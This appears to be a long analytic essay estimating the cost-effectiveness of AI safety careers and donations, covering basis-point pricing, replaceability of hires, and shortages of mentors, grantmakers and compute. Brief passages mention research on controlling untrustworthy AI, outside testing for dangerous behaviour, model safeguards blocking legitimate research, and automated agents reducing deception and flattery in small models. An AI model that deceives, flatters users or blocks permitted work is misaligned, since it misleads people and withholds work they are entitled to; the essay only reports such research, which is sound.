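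SoGive collected answers from this thread and a related post, found a median of $1 billion, and proposed a similar amount, £750 million, as its standard for a good project. But its list included value-based answers such as Sempere's, which ran from $99 billion upwards. If we keep only the guesses about costs and funding limits (Stein-Perlman's $50 million, Kiely's $100 million, Skade's $154 million, Linch's middle figure of $300 million and another commenter's $1 billion), the median is $154 million, so including the other answers made the standard about six times as lenient.

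### Starting from the whole field

Sempere published his thresholds in July 2026 but had calculated them some years earlier, for SoGive. The central one asks what it costs to avert a basis point by paying for ordinary technical safety research. It has four inputs:

- the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, or 1 to 200 basis points
- the community has 300 to 10,000 members
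- each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year
- the average member has worked in the field for 3 to 7 years

The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 14 basis points, 1,700 people, $102,000 and 4.6 years. Multiplying the last three gives a total cost for the community of about $800 million, or $57 million per basis point. Sempere ran a simulation over the full ranges and got a median of $27 million. Most of the difference probably comes from the shape of the distribution. He recommends beta distributions for probabilities, and one fitted to a range of 1 to 200 basis points has a median of around 30 rather than 14, which roughly halves the cost per basis point.

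The inputs are also out of date. SoGive noted that the community might have fewer members, shorter careers and a larger effect than Sempere assumed, which would lower the price, but that each person might cost more. Recent figures support the last point. The $1.6 billion expected from donors in 2026, divided among the 1,100 workers counted in September 2025, is about $1.5 million per person, ten times the top of Sempere's range. The funding and worker figures cover different dates and organisations, so the true gap may be smaller.

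This method gives an average price, but Sempere uses it to judge marginal grants. He defends this by citing MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Because MATS selects its fellows carefully, he expects money spent there to do at least as well as the community's average. He also counts only the good the community has done, and sets aside the possibility that it drew attention to AI and sped up its development.

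Sempere's other two thresholds are limits at either end. For the ambitious one, he imagines the existential risk community spending all its money, $3 billion to $15 billion, to eliminate all existential risk, which he puts at 7% to 30%. The median is $4.2 million per basis point. If every project were that cheap, the community could afford to remove the whole risk, so donors should be eager to fund anything cheaper. This limit rises with the money available. Stein-Perlman now expects AI safety philanthropy to have a total of more than $100 billion in present value. Putting $100 billion into Sempere's calculation raises the threshold to about $70 million, almost exactly what Stein-Perlman thinks a basis point costs today, so work that Sempere would once have called adequate may now deserve enthusiastic funding.

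For the weakest threshold, Sempere imagines a global project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and cuts the risk from 100% to zero. The median cost is $3.2 billion per basis point. He concedes that a limit for humanity doesn't strictly apply to a single donor, but he would reject any project that costs more, because even the whole world couldn't solve the problem at that price. Jones's baseline of roughly $900 billion per basis point is far above this limit.

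*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also starts with the whole field. In its median case, 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%. In the calculation, this means five percentage points, so the expected reduction is 2.5 points, or 10 microdooms per researcher. In the low case, 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by one point, which comes to 0.01 microdooms per researcher. If the 5% were a relative reduction of a 25% risk, the median case would fall to 2.5 microdooms per researcher.

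The post estimates that a year's work saves about 40 years of life in the low case and a million in the median case. The median figure is equivalent to one life for every five minutes of work, and matching it by giving to charity at £2,500 per life would take £62.5 million a year. This again compares safety work with global health, and doesn't estimate what the same money could do for AI safety.

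### Starting from one career

Hazem's bottom-up estimate is that a single student averts 0.4 microdooms, assuming a 25% probability of catastrophe. The original post mistakenly used a probability of 0.75%, which gives 0.013 microdooms.

Hazem supports the guess that 30% of the student's work would not have happened otherwise by noting that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. The same figures could support the opposite view, because a longer queue makes each applicant easier to replace.

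Hazem then converts risk into lives. About 3.3 billion people are born each generation, and Hazem assumes a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives an expected 165 billion future people. Hazem halves this to account for the chance that an AI catastrophe is not permanent, then adds everyone alive today, for a total of about 90 billion. At $4,000 per life saved, Hazem values the career at $13.6 million in donations to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. Hazem also discounts those donations, because AI might soon end poverty or kill the people they save. A donor would need to give about $5.1 million a year to match the career.

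The listed inputs don't reproduce this result. With a 0.75% probability, they give about 1,150 lives, or $4.6 million, a third of the published figure. Lowering the gain per doubling from 5% to 3% in Hazem's calculator also cuts the yearly figure from $5.1 million to $1 million, whereas a proportional cut would leave about $3 million. The calculator must contain another factor or a steeper curve that the post doesn't describe.

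Hazem's estimate is in dollars given to global health, which McAleese missed at first. He commented that the post made direct research look better to him than donating to the field, and another commenter pointed out that it made no such comparison. With a 25% probability, Hazem's result would rise to roughly $450 million in global health donations. At Stein-Perlman's rate of 1.5 microdooms per $1 million, a donor could avert the same 0.4 microdooms by giving about $280,000 to AI safety, or $80,000 for each year of the student's career.

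The only earlier calculation Hazem found was Jordan Taylor's, from 2022. Taylor estimated the value of a safety career under several sets of views about AI and the future, and got higher results than Hazem because most of those sets count far more future people. A commenter objected that Taylor had divided the field's chance of success by its headcount, which gives average rather than marginal impact, and suggested a 5% to 10% reduction in risk per doubling instead. Hazem's 5% is the bottom of that range. Taylor responded by adding a correction for marginal impact.

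### The Rethink Priorities figure

Rethink Priorities (2023) built a model for comparing AI safety with global health and animal welfare. One of its examples is an AI safety "megaproject" that costs $8 billion to $20 billion and, by one commenter's calculation from the default settings, lowers existential risk by about 0.6 percentage points over the next century. Sempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which is too low by a factor of about 80. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. Dividing the total cost by 5,000 instead of 60 gives Sempere's figures. Those figures would put the megaproject below even his ambitious cost threshold, but the correct cost is above his central one.

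The 0.6-point figure is itself too high because it assumes a 3% chance of success. The default settings give the project a 2.7% chance of having any effect and a 70% chance that the effect is good, so the chance of success is 1.9% and the reduction falls to about 0.38 points. There is also a 0.8% chance that the project backfires and raises the risk by 30% of what a success would remove. Subtracting this expected harm leaves about 0.33 points, or $240 million to $600 million per basis point.

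None of these estimates is Rethink Priorities' own view of what AI safety costs. In the discussion of the model's launch post, *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a team member told readers to put "very little trust" in the default settings. The team had hoped to supply authoritative numbers but could not agree on them. The average also depends on a few extreme cases because success is so rare. The model ran 150,000 simulations by default, but a commenter noted that it could take billions to show the advantage of existential risk work. The group has since moved on to dividing money between causes, and in May 2026 it launched a fund that splits donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities, 2026).

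### The estimates side by side

The table lists the estimates in order of price, assuming a cost of $100,000 a year for those that describe a career. Some estimates cover all existential risks, and others cover only AI.

| Estimate | Method | Key assumption | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, ambitious threshold (published 2026) | All funds ÷ all risk | The money could remove the whole risk | $4.2 million |
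| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, median case (2026) | Field's effect ÷ researchers | 50% chance of removing 5 points | $5 million (10 microdooms per career) |
| Sempere, technical research (published 2026) | Field's effect ÷ its cost | Field has removed 0.01 to 2 points | $27 million |
| Stein-Perlman (2021) | Personal judgement | Typical spending | $50 million |
| Stein-Perlman (2026) | Personal judgement | Extra money for nonprofits | $67 million |
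| Hazem, 25% risk (2026) | One career | 5% per doubling, 30% not replaced | $85 million (0.4 microdooms per career) |
| Linch (2021) | Extrapolation from one project | Most that donors should pay | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Rethink Priorities megaproject (2023) | Simulation | 3% chance of success | $133 million to $333 million |
| Skade (2021) | Risk if funds disappeared | Losing $2 billion adds 0.13 points | $154 million |
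| Hazem, 0.75% risk (2026) | One career | As above | $2.8 billion (0.013 microdooms per career) |
| Sempere, weakest threshold (published 2026) | Cost of a global project | It removes a risk of 100% | $3.2 billion |
| Open Philanthropy (cited 2021) | Break-even with global health | A pandemic project sets the minimum | $20 billion |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low case (2026) | Field's effect ÷ researchers | 1% chance of removing 1 point | $20 billion (0.01 microdooms per career) |
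| Taylor (2022) | Field's effect ÷ researchers | Varies with the reader's opinions | No single figure |

### Which assumptions matter most

The effect of the whole field is the largest source of spread in the estimates. In Sempere's central threshold, this input covers a 200-fold range, the size of the community covers a 33-fold range, and the other two inputs each cover only about a twofold range. If the four are independent and roughly lognormal, the field's effect accounts for about two-thirds of the variance on a logarithmic scale. The LessWrong post shows the same pattern: its low and median cases differ 4,000-fold in price, with a factor of 250 from the field's expected effect and the remaining factor of 16 from the amount of work it takes.

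The next factor is the probability of catastrophe. Varying it alone changes Hazem's result by a factor of 33. Skade and Stein-Perlman don't visibly use it in their guesses, which state the reduction in risk in absolute terms.

People also disagree about how much less good the next dollar does than the average one. Skade's numbers imply that it does a little under half as much good, while Stein-Perlman's imply about a thirtieth. Applying these ratios to Sempere's average price of $27 million would give marginal prices of roughly $60 million and $800 million.

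Some gaps between estimates have little to do with the value of research. The median researcher in the LessWrong post averts 10 microdooms and Hazem's student averts 0.4, a 24-fold difference. But their estimates for a year of average research, 2 microdooms and 0.8, differ only 2.4-fold. The rest of the gap comes from the student's shorter career (a factor of 1.4), a discount for inexperience (2.1), and the chance that someone else would have done the work (3.3). Studies of hiring and of junior researchers' output could narrow the range for the last two factors, but nobody has found a way to measure the effect of the whole field.

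## What is lost if one person does not take a safety job?

Hazem's guess that 30% of a student's work would not have happened otherwise is an estimate of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same job about as well. In the simplest argument about replaceability, an employer has one post and several good applicants, and will hire somebody. If the best applicant's work would be worth 100 and the runner-up's 90, the best applicant adds only 10 by taking the job.

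### How the argument changed

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, made counterfactual impact one of its key ideas when it started. Its early post *Just what is making a difference* equated this with making a difference. By that standard, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves far fewer than 100 lives, because another surgeon would have done most of them. Taking a job from someone better can even do harm. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to revive a patient and damages the patient's spine.

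The replaceability argument seemed to favour well-paid careers over charity work. Someone else would do the charity job, but the next person in line for a banking job probably wouldn't donate much of the salary. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2014) gave replaceability as one of four reasons to compare charity work with a well-paid, morally neutral career.

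Benjamin Todd, who went on to run 80,000 Hours, had already found a flaw in the simple version. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), he pointed out that the runner-up takes another job and displaces someone there, who displaces someone else in turn. 80,000 Hours still sometimes presented the simple version, and apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It had occasionally suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and worried that this had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

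The 2015 post gave three reasons the simple argument goes too far. The employer may find nobody else at that salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the runner-up is free to do something else useful. The post also warned against using replaceability to excuse harmful work, since even half of a large harm is large. This warning also applies to a candidate who believes that a job at an AI company would speed up dangerous technology.

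In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) define a "replaceability factor" as a person's true impact divided by their apparent impact. This is close to the factor c in the chain that most estimates multiply, but it also includes diminishing returns, which the chain may already count elsewhere. Todd guesses that supply and demand effects halve a person's impact on average. He considers this a small correction and tells people to think more about their fit for a job and the importance of the work.

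In estimates of absolute impact, uncertainty about the effect of the whole field is far larger than uncertainty about replaceability. But the field's effect multiplies the value of every safety job, so it largely cancels out when someone compares two of them. A twofold difference in replaceability could then decide which job is better.

### A formula with three parts

The three reasons from 2015 fit into one formula:

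impact = p × V + (1 − p) × (G + D) − B

- V is the value of the applicant's work in the post.
- p is the chance that the post stays empty if the applicant declines.
- G is the quality gap, meaning how much more the applicant would achieve than the runner-up.
- D is the value of what the runner-up does elsewhere after losing the post.
- B is the value of the applicant's own next-best option.

D and B should include only good that would not have happened anyway. The simple argument sets p and D to zero and leaves out B.

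The best available figures for V and G come from Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, which polled 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism decision-makers. They said how much money would make them indifferent between hiring their first and second choices, and between filling a role and leaving it empty. The table combines their average answers with assumed values for the other inputs. The dollar amounts measure what the work is worth to the employer.

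| | Junior research post | Hard-to-fill senior post | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, value of the applicant's work | $272,000 | $1,450,000 | Survey |
| G, gap between first and second choice | $89,000 | $455,000 | Survey |
| p, chance the post stays empty | 5% | 50% | Assumed |
| D, runner-up's work elsewhere | $50,000 | $300,000 | Assumed |
| B, applicant's next-best option | $70,000 | $400,000 | Assumed |
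| Impact | $76,000 | about $700,000 | Formula |
| Impact as a share of V | 28% | 48% | Formula |

For the junior post, the chance that it stays empty contributes $14,000 (5% of $272,000). The gap between the applicant and the runner-up, together with the runner-up's other work, contributes $132,000 (95% of $139,000). The total is $146,000, which falls to $76,000 after subtracting the value of the applicant's next-best option. An applicant whose next-best option was worth more than $146,000 should turn the job down.

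The junior result depends heavily on the runner-up. If the runner-up finds nothing useful to do, the impact drops from $76,000 to $28,000. The senior result depends more on whether the post would stay empty. If the chance of that is 5% instead of 50%, the impact drops from about $700,000 to $390,000.

### How large is the gap between first and second choices?

In the survey, the gap is about a third of the value of filling the post, for both junior and senior roles. That is close to Hazem's 30%, but the survey is weak evidence for that figure. The respondents came from the effective altruism movement in general, they had half an hour for the whole survey, and some found these questions too difficult. Their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so a few large ones pull up the averages. The median gaps were only $50,000 for a junior hire and $225,000 for a senior one. Respondents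 may also have remembered a successful colleague as their first choice and had to imagine how their second choice would have done.

Whether a larger pool of applicants narrows the gap between the best two depends on how ability is distributed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tested this by drawing imaginary applicants at random. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrank as the pool grew and levelled off at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a lognormal distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, the gap grew. A larger pool contains more people who might come close to the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, and in the lognormal simulation the second effect was stronger.

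80,000 Hours was unsure which distribution fits real jobs, though it suspected a long tail in difficult, creative work such as research. Real applicants may differ less from one another than the simulated ones, because very weak candidates don't apply and the most accomplished want more senior jobs.

Employers also misjudge applicants. The gaps shrank when the simulation multiplied each applicant's true ability by a random error, typically between 0.4 and 2.2. The candidate an employer ranks first may not be the best, so an offer is only moderate evidence that the person who gets it is hard to replace.

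The gap between the last person hired and the next applicant is much smaller when an employer hires many people at once. With ten places and lognormal ability, the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the difference between the best two. Someone who gets the last place on a large team or fellowship therefore adds little by being better than the next applicant, even if the strongest person in the same intake is almost irreplaceable.

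### Where the displaced candidate goes

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a forum post by a civil servant, gives the example of a software developer who takes a job at Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B, and the developer B would have hired goes to Charity C, which would otherwise have hired someone not fully qualified.

Suppose the gap is $20,000 at A, $20,000 at B and $60,000 at C. The first developer's decision is then worth $100,000, but only $20,000 of that is visible at A. The other $80,000 is D in the formula. The chain ends at C if the person displaced there leaves charity work, but if that person fills a post that would have stayed empty, the whole value of that post counts too.

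These chains of displacement are longer when the other candidates share the applicant's aims, because a displaced candidate keeps looking for useful work. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that this partly offsets replaceability. If someone equally good would certainly have taken the job, the applicant frees that person to do something else, whereas if nobody would have taken it, the applicant gets credit for all the work.

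This depends on other useful jobs being available. If a field has 100 good posts and more than 100 capable people, the last person displaced won't find a comparable post. Junior AI safety research may be near that point, since applications to MATS are growing much faster than the number of working researchers. *More sharing of top candidates*, a memo written for a 2025 meeting of effective altruism leaders, argues that organisations should refer rejected finalists to one another but seldom do. Sharing these candidates would raise D with little extra work, because the first employer has already vetted them.

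People who share broad aims may still disagree about priorities. According to *Replaceability with differing priorities*, someone who takes a contested post may mostly advance the priorities of the people they displace. For example, a researcher worried about deceptive AI who takes a safety job might free a colleague to work on global health, which the researcher values much less.

D can also be negative. *Hiring*, a forum post, notes that a top candidate can't know whether the runner-up, if rejected, would go into AI capabilities research. If that work did $100,000 of harm, the junior applicant's impact would be about −$67,000, and the applicant would do more good by withdrawing.

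### Does one more applicant create one more job?

Economics offers a way to estimate how often these chains end in an extra job. In the model used in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), one more person willing to do a job pushes its pay down very slightly. Employers respond by creating a few more jobs, and some workers respond by leaving for other industries. The expected number of extra jobs is

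extra jobs per extra applicant = e_d ÷ (e_s + e_d)

where e_d is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%, and e_s is the elasticity of supply, the percentage of workers who leave. If the two are equal, each extra applicant adds half a job.

80,000 Hours used this model to compare several kinds of work:

- Where the number of places is fixed, as in British barristers' training, an extra applicant adds almost no jobs.
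- In banking and consultancy, where people can easily move to other industries, an extra applicant adds less than half a job.
- In charities, where people strongly want to stay, an extra applicant adds perhaps half a job to one job.
- Where an employer hires everyone above a certain standard, an extra qualified applicant adds almost one job.

These figures come from reasoning about each industry, because economists have rarely measured the elasticities. The model also treats all workers as equally skilled, so it leaves out the quality gap.

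The strongest case against replaceability is an employer that hires everyone who meets its standards. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which he says expands as fast as it can find qualified people, so a new employee there takes nobody else's place. A commenter named Paul objected that as more good people enter an industry, each extra hire becomes less valuable and firms raise their standards. Even an employer that never turns away a qualified applicant may therefore hire fewer people later because one more joined now.

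Todd told Koehler and colleagues that a fast-growing organisation may take years to reach the size at which its hiring bar would rise. People often leave a job within a few years, so a new employee could be irreplaceable for their whole time there.

### How replaceability differs between roles

In 2020 Todd told Koehler and colleagues that DeepMind and OpenAI had plenty of money, and that anyone good enough at technical safety research could usually get a job. If that still holds, a strong researcher who declines an offer from a company's safety team leaves it one person smaller. But the remark is six years old, and many more people now want to do this research. The runner-up for a job on one of these teams may also be more likely than most to go into capabilities work.

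Independent organisations hire in smaller numbers, so one refusal can matter a lot. In a round that Todd discussed, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had more than 100 applicants with very strong CVs, gave trials to 12 and hired five. Todd thought it could easily have afforded to hire more if it had found more people who met its standard. Another possible explanation for hiring only five is the work of training and managing new staff.

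Coefficient Giving reported a similar pattern in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). It said that its AI teams routinely end hiring rounds with fewer people than planned, and that when a strong candidate declines, the result is often "just one fewer grantmaker." It also said that they had extended a deadline because too few people had applied. However, the post was a recruitment notice and gave no count of failed rounds. In the comments, the writer Scott Alexander complained that organisations plead for applicants and then reject thousands of very smart people. Another commenter suspected that the extension was meant to make the job look more selective.

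A job can attract many applicants and still go unfilled if few of them are good enough, so the number of applicants is weak evidence about p. Employers may also prefer leaving a post empty to hiring their second choice. The median respondent in Rethink Priorities' survey valued a second-choice junior hire at $95,000, which may be no more than the hire costs. 80,000 Hours suggests testing this more directly by asking the employer what it would do if the candidate said no.

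General labour-market research suggests that specialists are harder to replace. In work connected to a study of what happens at firms after a worker dies, Lazarus estimates that replacement costs are almost three times as large in thin labour markets as in thick ones. AI safety has many narrow specialities, but this research did not cover them.

In government, the number of posts is often fixed, so an extra applicant may add no jobs. Timing can matter more than ability. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes how normal hiring takes too long in an emergency such as COVID-19, so someone who already has security clearance can do work that would otherwise go undone. It also suggests that a machine-learning expert willing to take a government job could probably find one that would otherwise have stayed empty. For political jobs, the runner-up may want quite different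 policies, which makes G larger and D smaller or even negative.

Founders usually have no runner-up, because the post doesn't exist until they create it. For them, p is the chance that nobody else would have started a similar organisation in time. That chance is lower when a funder has already chosen the project and is looking for someone to lead it, as Coefficient Giving now often does. Such a search can still fail. agent18's *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* reports that the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, which works outside AI safety, filled only 17 of about 20 places in 2019 and would have taken more people if more applicants had been good enough. The next year it received more than ten times as many applications and expected to find more suitable founders than it had grants for. So a founder who was nearly irreplaceable one year could have had several possible substitutes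 the next.

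## Is the field short of people, money, mentors or computing power?

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most. For Charity Entrepreneurship, it was founders in 2019 and money in 2020. In AI safety, people have named researchers, senior staff, grantmakers, money and computing power as the binding constraint, and several of these answers can be right at once.

### Why the value of one input depends on the others

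Suppose a senior researcher can mentor five juniors, and a junior without a mentor produces nothing useful. Then

productive juniors = the smaller of (juniors) and (5 × mentors)

Suppose each mentor can supervise five juniors, and juniors are productive only when supervised. With 200 juniors and 20 mentors, only 100 juniors are productive, so adding a mentor makes five more productive and adding a junior has no effect. With 50 mentors, there is spare supervision, so an additional junior would be productive but an additional mentor would have no effect. Similarly, extra money does little for a team that has nobody to supervise new staff, but it helps a lot if the team has idle mentors and no budget for salaries.

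Teams in the same field can be short of different things. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) notes that Coefficient Giving avoids whole groups of projects because of constraints on its positioning. Those projects may be short of money while a research group that Coefficient Giving funds generously is short of mentors. "Talent-constrained" is also too vague, because teams can lack different skills. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) recommends naming the specific skill that is missing.

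Inputs are seldom as rigid as in the mentor example. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For labour L and computing power K, with equal weights,

output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table starts with one unit of each input, which gives an output of 1, and then increases labour alone. The first and third rows show the formula's limits at 0 and 1.

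| σ | Output with 2 units of labour | Output with 100 units of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 |

Unless σ is close to zero, its exact value makes little difference when labour doubles, but it makes a very large difference when labour grows a hundredfold, as could happen if AI systems did the research.

### How many people work on AI safety?

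The figure of 1,100 full-time workers comes from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed the AI safety organisations he could find, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at its staff. This gave about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. He estimated that the number of technical workers was growing by 21% a year and the number of non-technical workers by about 30%. At those rates, the total would be about 1,380 in September 2026. Zurek looked for a reliable count for 2026 and found none.

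Commenters objected that the count misses many people. It lists 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, but one commenter thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese had worked partly from the companies' published research, and agreed that he might have missed people at firms that were growing quickly. The count also leaves out academics who study safety outside safety organisations, and engineers who spend only part of their time on safety. But it also includes some people at safety organisations who do other work.

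Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimate of the technical field's size in 2016 had risen from under 50 people in his 2022 count to over 100 in the new one. If he keeps discovering people years late, the commenter reasoned, the true current figure may be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200. But some of that rise comes from a new assumption that every organisation had its present size from the day it opened, which inflates the counts for the early years.

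With 1,200 technical and 500 non-technical workers, the headcount calculation from earlier would credit the next career with about 10 microdooms instead of 16.

### Too many juniors for the available mentors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. Many described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations with money to spend still hire only people who can work almost alone from the start. Since a bad hire uses up scarce supervision, these organisations rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. Some large organisations had room for new staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

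Teichman's study summarises impressions. MATS chose the organisations, most of them technical, and the study doesn't report how many lacked mentors or how many juniors each mentor could take. MATS trains junior researchers and asked readers for donations at the end, so it has an interest in how people see the field's needs. But the main finding doesn't obviously support training more juniors, which makes it somewhat more believable.

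Figures from training programmes also suggest that people are queuing to enter the field. Zurek expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the entire field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some still leave places empty. Only about seven fellowships prepare people for roles outside research, such as operations and programme management, and together they take around 300 fellows a year.

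There is a similar shortage outside research. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's requirements. Zurek heard that most candidates are either junior people who care about the mission or senior people who don't. An unfilled senior role can hold up other hiring, because a good head of operations might allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. This person is comparable to one of the 20 mentors in the mentor example.

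Zurek's review covers about three years of posts and documents on hiring, but it is only partly independent of the MATS study because it draws heavily on material from MATS. For grantmaking, it draws heavily on material from Coefficient Giving. Zurek, who had been in the field for four months, found almost no current public information about hiring at policy organisations and no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

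### Are there too few grantmakers?

Grantmakers find projects for donors and judge which are worth funding. Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers in AI safety worldwide. In a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, lukeprog wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, lukeprog wrote, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year."

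At Stein-Perlman's rate of 1.5 microdooms per $1 million, grants of $30 million to $100 million avert 45 to 150 microdooms. A new grantmaker can't claim all of that, since the money would otherwise still be granted, but later. If a year's delay reduced the grants' value by a fifth, the grantmaker would avert 9 to 30 microdooms a year, not counting any benefit from choosing better projects.

Scott Alexander doubted that the money had to wait. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers for a month or two and moves millions of dollars on fairly simple reasoning. Coefficient Giving could copy this approach if it works, and the fund should stop if it does harm.

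lukeprog replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors, its next project may fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or it may be waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year. Most of the new staff time would go to what lukeprog called active grantmaking, in which staff identify a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit a founder. This takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

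Marcus Abramovitch questioned the staffing ratio. He extrapolated McAleese's count to 1,400 workers, assumed 50 grantmakers, and got 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations of typical size. Many of those workers are at companies or in government and need no grants, and renewing a familiar grant should be quick. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low. They also thought the relevant comparison was with people who could work in the field if somebody funded them, since much of a grantmaker's job is to bring such people in. Abramovitch was unconvinced and argued that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

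Others asked why Coefficient Giving didn't accept weaker candidates or do less checking. lukeprog said that managers' time was also scarce, so this is partly another shortage of supervisors. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, thought that funders had already relaxed their checks over the past year. There were more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that one applicant later posted, but here too the number of applicants is weak evidence.

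Both sides could be right about different grants. Alexander's proposal needs little staff time, so if the next $10 million at METR or MATS is worth spending, a shortage of grantmakers is a poor reason to hold it back. Creating new organisations does need staff. Aaron Scher, another commenter, identified the most important disagreement, which is whether active grantmaking works. He expected it to be hard and had seen no evidence of its success rate. lukeprog reported "strong success" but gave no figures. Comparing organisations started this way with ordinary renewals of similar cost would help settle the dispute.

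### What outside researchers lack

In *Resource Democratization*, an older survey of more than 500 AI researchers in universities and industry, respondents worried less about computing power, or compute, than about talent and data. Safety researchers outside the large companies now report trouble with both compute and access to models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists $1,000 in usage credits, sometimes more, as the standard award in Anthropic's programme for outsiders. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers often share a single connection to a new model and quickly reach its usage limit. Some now get days rather than weeks to test a model before release.

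Money solves only some of this. The mid-2026 forum post *Model access for third parties* describes five ways in which outsiders fall behind company staff, from the most to the least serious in the author's view:

- Companies keep some models to themselves.
- They release other models months after staff begin using them.
- Safeguards on public models block some legitimate work.
- Prices and usage limits prevent large projects.
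- Outsiders can't fine-tune the models for their own tasks.

Delayed access to AI models matters more as AI speeds up research. Using a forecast from the AI Futures Project, the author estimates that company staff could develop software 84 times as fast in February 2029 as they would without AI, while outsiders who got the same models three months late would work only 9 times as fast. The author thinks this overstates the gap, because AI will probably help less with the kinds of work outsiders do.

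The author expected safeguards to be a minor obstacle, but outside researchers disagreed in the comments. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been a "huge issue" for their work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Another said that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, had no access to Anthropic's Claude Fable without strict filters on AI research. METR, however, had received a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for pre-release testing. Donors can't buy this kind of permission, so a well-funded team may still be unable to do the work.

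### Should donors save money for compute?

Stein-Perlman thinks compute could become the largest use of AI safety money. During an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI, donors could buy compute to run AI researchers and their experiments. Stein-Perlman tentatively values this at 0.4 microdooms per $1 million, or perhaps 1 if donors invest the money very well beforehand. Both figures are below the 1.5 for extra money given to nonprofits now.

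The case for compute therefore depends on how much money can usefully be spent on each option. Stein-Perlman estimates that funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would cost about $7 billion in present value, a small fraction of what donors will probably have. Compute could absorb tens of billions. At 0.4 microdooms per $1 million, spending $30 billion on compute would lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points.

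Stein-Perlman calls these estimates "very unstable" and isn't sure that donors will be able to buy compute at all, or use it well. Sellers may prefer other customers, and companies may keep their best models private. Some people want to start spending earlier. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a member of Apollo Research urges funders to support projects that can each spend $100 million or more on AI labour. *Just Compute* proposes a nonprofit that would buy chips for academic and nonprofit researchers. Spending now would at least show whether safety teams can use compute on this scale.

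### What becomes scarce when AI does the research?

For some safety work, AI systems already make researchers' time much less scarce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten faults, such as deception or flattery, in small language models. The agents proposed and tried training methods, then improved them using scores on public tests. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

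The comparison favours the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. But Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150 an hour, while each agent used about $4 an hour of model time, not counting the chips for training. A full 48-hour run of five agents costs about $960 in model time, nearly all of Anthropic's standard $1,000 credit for outsiders.

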